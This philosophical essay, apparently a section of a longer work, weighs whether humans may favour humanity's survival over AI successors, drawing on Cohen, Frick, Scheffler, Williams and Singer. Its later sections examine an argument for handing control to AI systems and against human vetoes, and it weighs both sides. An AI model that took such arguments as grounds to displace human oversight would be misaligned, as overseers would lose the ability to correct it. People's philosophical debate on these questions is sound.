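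Someone unsure which of these views is correct has good reason to prefer coexistence. In the example, coexistence is never more than 1% below the best outcome on the total view, because humans use so little of the resources. On the narrow view it ties for best, and it spares people the childlessness that gradual replacement would require. Replacement is clearly better only in the eyes of someone confident that AI systems would be happy, that they would use resources much more efficiently than humans, and that the small share of resources humans need is worth more than the survival of the species.

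## Whether humans may favour the survival of humanity

Someone could accept that AI systems would be happier than humans and still refuse to let them replace humanity. Most parents wouldn't swap their child for a happier one, even if they agreed that the swap would increase total happiness. Several philosophers think people have good reasons of this kind for wanting humanity to survive. The obvious objection is that these reasons are just a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

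### Keeping what already has value

G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher, defended one conservative idea in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. They can also value it because of its relation to them, as someone might value their grandmother's ring. Cohen added more briefly that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

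Suppose a city could knock down its medieval cathedral and build a more beautiful one. Cohen thinks the citizens have a reason to refuse, though other reasons can outweigh it. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains his essay, calls this bias towards what already exists "non-absolute".

In the worked example from population ethics, peaceful replacement scored at best about 1% more than coexistence, but about 96 times as much as humans continuing alone. A very slight bias towards what exists is therefore enough to make coexistence preferable to replacement, but it would take an enormous bias to make a world with no AI successors preferable.

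Cohen's argument applies less clearly to gradual replacement, in which nobody destroys any existing person. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of the intuition behind Cohen's view and finds problems with two of them. He favours the third, object-affecting conservatism, which focuses on what happens to the valuable object itself, much as person-affecting views focus on what happens to people. If he is right, gradual replacement is objectionable only if humanity is itself a valuable object, in addition to the people who belong to it.

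The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. Mogensen groups him with Cohen for this reason. Unlike the total view, Frick's argument gives no reason to create as many happy people as possible. Someone who values tigers for their own sake wants tigers to exist, but doesn't want to fill every forest with them. A modest human population could be enough, and it would leave nearly all the universe's resources for AI systems.

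Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity would consist in. *‘Humanity’*, a paper that takes up his question, suggests that few people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all living humans. People seem to think of it more as a corporate entity, independent of its members. A company can replace all its staff and still be the same company, so a successionist could ask why AI systems shouldn't be humanity's next members and carry on its science, literature and laws. AI systems could carry on some of this, but much of human culture is about hunger, childbirth, ageing and death, which they could write about but wouldn't live through.

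People who think we should always produce the most value can reply to Cohen that the old cathedral's history is part of its value, so the new one wouldn't be better. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that this explains many of Cohen's cases. On this view, humanity's history would be a reason to preserve humanity, but enough value elsewhere could outweigh that reason.

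Another critic accepts that people would rather keep their actual loved ones than have better relationships with strangers, but thinks this only shows that love distorts people's preferences, usually in a fortunate way. This position is consistent, but it implies that the parents who won't swap their child are making a mistake, even if we should be glad they make it.

Cohen's bias also favours whatever exists at the time. Once AI systems with valuable lives existed, the bias would be a reason not to delete them to make room for better models or for humans.

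### Why later generations matter to people alive now

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler used "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought most people would lose interest in many of their projects, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives. In another case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so there is no next generation, though nobody dies early.

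Scheffler concludes in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to people than their own. If humanity were about to disappear, people would find it much harder to care about other things than they do when they think about their own deaths.

Gradual replacement would be very like the infertile world, except that AI systems would be there afterwards. How much comfort people could take from that depends on their projects. A mathematician who wants her proof finished might be content for an AI to finish it, but a cancer researcher who hopes to save patients in fifty years' time would not be comforted, because there would be no patients. Shiller and Danaher may be right that artificial offspring could give the last humans something to live for, but such offspring couldn't make every project worth continuing.

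Scheffler relies on how he expects people to react. People already know that humanity will end one day but don't despair, presumably because the end seems so far away. His argument therefore supports humanity lasting for many more generations, but not forever. It would also lose its force if the last generations were content to have AI successors.

Toby Handfield also starts from the fact that our species won't exist forever. He argues that the main reasons to prolong its existence are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects that they will eventually favour hastening humanity's end, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict. If he is right, people who want humanity to last as long as possible have to defend partiality.

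### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer made the case against this kind of partiality famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined speciesism as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species, and credited the word to Richard Ryder. He drew on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. Sutton asks people to take that point of view when he describes AI as a great transition.

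Bernard Williams replied in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, that there is no such point of view. He thought people who feel insignificant under the stars are confused, because they imagine that humanity has failed a test of cosmic importance when no such test exists. He found it unsurprising that human beings are important to human beings. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we don't need to know anything else about them before we try to rescue them.

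Williams denied that favouring humans works in the same way as racism. Racists who have to justify themselves rarely offer skin colour alone as a reason. They make false claims about intelligence or character, which help to keep them in power. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Williams admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice, but he thought his opponents' view was no better justified. If they say that self-awareness and rationality are what matter, they must explain why, and if they answer that people value these qualities, he can reply that people value humanity too.

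*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of critical teaching notes, raises two good objections. Critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view, because someone can deny that humans are more important while speaking from a human one. And if favouring humans is a form of group loyalty, Williams still has to show that it is an acceptable form. It isn't enough to show that people can be loyal to humanity without holding false beliefs about the universe, since people can be loyal to a criminal gang without holding them either.

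Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends only on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon. Few of us would be very bothered, so he concludes that species can't be what matters. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by answering that the ordinary idea of a human being is older than genetics, and that we would count our silicon neighbours as human. This answers Savulescu's objection, but if silicon neighbours can be human, some AI systems might be too.

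Williams ended with a case that closely resembles a handover to benevolent AI. Kind, reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expected utilitarians to collaborate and others to resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?", a line quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

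Grau reports that Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would decide to remove humanity, but if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought people should accept it. This is a good answer to anyone who would defend humanity however badly it behaved. But it doesn't settle the case of the kind aliens, because the two sides disagree about what is right. If loyalty to one's own species is sometimes a moral reason, the resisters may be doing what is right.

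### Family or race

Most people approve of favouring one's family and disapprove of favouring one's race. This is partly because the worst racism denies people what everyone is owed, such as safety and freedom, while favouring one's family need not. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and not for a stranger's, but he may not rob the stranger to do so.

Whether favouring humans is more like one or the other therefore depends on facts about AI minds. Nobody can wrong them if they feel nothing and want nothing. If they can suffer, it matters whether they already exist. Deciding not to create AI successors is like a couple's decision not to have another child, whereas tormenting existing AI minds because they aren't human is like racism. It also matters how much the AI minds need what humans keep for themselves. People should be wary of any belief about AI minds that suits them,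 since slaveholders also found it convenient to believe that the people they owned felt less pain.

Relationships matter too, and they may not depend on species. Someone who has known an AI system for thirty years might have closer ties to it than to a human who will be born in ten thousand years.

One opponent of successionism concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological humans could meet, and bases the objection on a preference for one's own kind. The writer wouldn't kill or sterilise family members to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and sees no reason to treat humanity differently. The writer accepts gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses the change, as when apes slowly evolved into humans, and contrasts this with a case in which the apes breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good,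 peacefully sterilise the apes and take over. If extinction were nearly certain anyway, however, the writer thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

In one of several replies, a reader pointed out that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, which they work hard to suppress, so having an instinct does not mean endorsing it. That is true, but most people do endorse their love for their families after thinking about it.

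Another reader argued that anyone happy for their grandchildren to replace them is already a successionist, and disagrees with other successionists only about which successors are acceptable. Someone parodied this by saying that anyone willing to be bad to evil people must favour bad things. The parody is fair, since an unclear boundary can still separate clear cases. But the reader also asked what "my kind" means, and whether it would include an alien adopted by one's grandchildren. The writer's argument needs an answer to that question, because if upbringing and affection are enough to make an alien one of the family, they might be enough for an AI.

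A third reader doubted the condition that each generation must endorse the change, because when he was younger he fought for months against changes he now fully approves of. His case shows that people can be wrong to resist a change. But approval afterwards is weak evidence that the change was good, since the victims of Williams's aliens would presumably approve too.

Others said that a superintelligence that did what people want would never replace them against their will. But people want different things. Most of humanity might decide, after reflection, that it is cruel to have a child without genetic or other enhancements, and an AI that served the majority might then stop everyone else from having unenhanced children.

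The critic who compared succession to replacing a forest with plastic plants appeals to something closer to ownership than to kinship. The critic argues that people may keep their own part of the universe, and that they and their descendants may go on living and holding power. Similarly, nobody has to show that they make better use of their home than anyone else would in order to keep it.

One reader felt no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AI systems, and expected neither to share his values. That explains why he doesn't want to preserve the human line, but it gives him no claim on the share belonging to people who do. Another reader asked what would happen if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering among AI systems. This objection is more serious, because owning something doesn't entitle anyone to use it to make others suffer.

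### AI systems as children

The title of Moravec's *Mind Children* suggests that AI systems are humanity's children. If they are, people who favour their own kind might have a reason to welcome succession. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring, though he told Patel it was strange that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough. He said that the Nazis were human, and that people would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Kinship can be a reason to care about someone, but it isn't evidence that they would use power well.

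Patel preferred to compare AI developers to parents who don't plan their children's careers but try to give them good values. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton answered that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents. He is right, but parents who expect this usually still care whether their children become murderers.

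The claim that kinship is a choice also creates a problem for Sutton. If people can make AI systems their kin just by deciding to, kinship can't be their reason for doing so. Adoptive parents choose to become parents, but they have other reasons, such as wanting to raise a child. If kinship depends on facts instead, people need to know which facts. Some who regard AI systems as descendants expect them to inherit human humour, love, stories, democracy and law. AI systems may inherit some of these, but people should wait to see which ones before accepting them as heirs.

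Even if AI systems are humanity's children, humanity has human children too, and parents don't take the birth of a second child as a reason to get rid of the first. Anyone who welcomes AI systems because they are *ours* is being partial, so they can't consistently dismiss loyalty to humans as speciesism.

### Handing over to avoid moral mistakes

The fullest recent argument for giving up control to AI, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), includes the worry that humans would mistreat AI minds. It argues that AI systems should eventually make most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

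Nearly every past society engaged in oppression, unnecessary wars or torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid comparable mistakes. Humans give almost no thought to the suffering of wild animals, and might neglect digital minds in the same way. If most future minds are digital, that neglect could be the worst mistake in history. AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to cope with very rapid change. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world not guided by any moral theory would achieve less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between theories, and that the compromise would achieve less than a tenth of what is possible. If so, human control could waste over 99% of the future's potential value.

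The essay recommends AI systems that keep changing their values in response to good arguments. It rejects systems that would just preserve today's values, because they would also preserve today's mistakes. Before handing over control, people should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, are excellent at philosophy and have made good decisions about smaller matters, such as running a company. An early handover should be reversible by some legal process. Humans could also keep the solar system and let AI systems decide what happens beyond it.

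Bentham's Bulldog presents a dilemma to people who fear that such a future would be alien. Over long periods, values either stay fixed or drift. Fixing ours would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. If values drift, the future will be alien anyway, and it would be better if they drifted towards the truth.

The dilemma is a good argument against anyone who wants their descendants to agree with them about everything. But people can also care about how values change. Many would accept their great-grandchildren's strange opinions if they came from generations of living and arguing together, but would object to the same opinions if a foreign power had imposed them.

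Testing whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans would also be difficult. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. But philosophers don't agree on the answers, so they could judge how well a system argues without knowing whether its surprising conclusions were correct. Those conclusions matter most, since a handover changes little when humans and AI systems already agree.

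One reader objected that whoever could rewrite the AI systems would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that systems controlled by a company or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and so wouldn't qualify. The reader answered that the systems could be virtuous when they took power and still be rewritten later. The essay's main safeguard is to require AI systems from several rival companies to agree, which would help only as long as nobody could tamper with all of them.

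AI systems could advise while humans decide. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people would ignore unwelcome advice, as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The comparison leaves out how much is at stake in each decision. Suppose the AI systems are right in 99 out of 100 disagreements. A veto then blocks 99 good decisions for every bad one, and is worthwhile only if the bad decision would do more than 99 times as much harm as blocking an average good one. That is very unlikely for everyday decisions but quite plausible for irreversible ones, because people can't undo their own extinction but can later approve a good plan they blocked.

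Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human control is the safer starting point, since humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But reformers had a chance to change those institutions because the people who ran them grew old, quarrelled and needed the cooperation of others, and a superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses.

### Existence, self-government and ruling others

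Cohen, Frick and Scheffler give good arguments for humanity's continued existence. Not all of these arguments can justify preserving humanity whatever the sacrifice, but the sacrifice would be small if a human population needed only a tiny share of the available resources. The charge of speciesism would also be much weaker, because humans wouldn't wrong others by keeping so little.

These arguments support human control less strongly than human survival. Humanity could survive under AI rulers, and the cancer researcher would still have patients to help. Cohen's bias could also cover self-government, which is a valuable thing that already exists, and Williams's resisters would fight for it. But loyalty to a group is at most a reason for the group to run its own affairs. One of Williams's examples is Basque separatism, and a Basque who wants the Basques to govern themselves has no claim to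 govern the rest of Spain. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify human self-government, with enough power to defend it, but not permanent human rule over billions of AI minds with interests of their own.

The case for caution before an irreversible step doesn't depend on favouring humans. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who wants a handover, accepts it. A successor that deserved power in 2100 would probably still deserve it in 2200. If AI minds were suffering under human rule in the meantime, humans would have to stop it straight away, before settling who should govern in the end.
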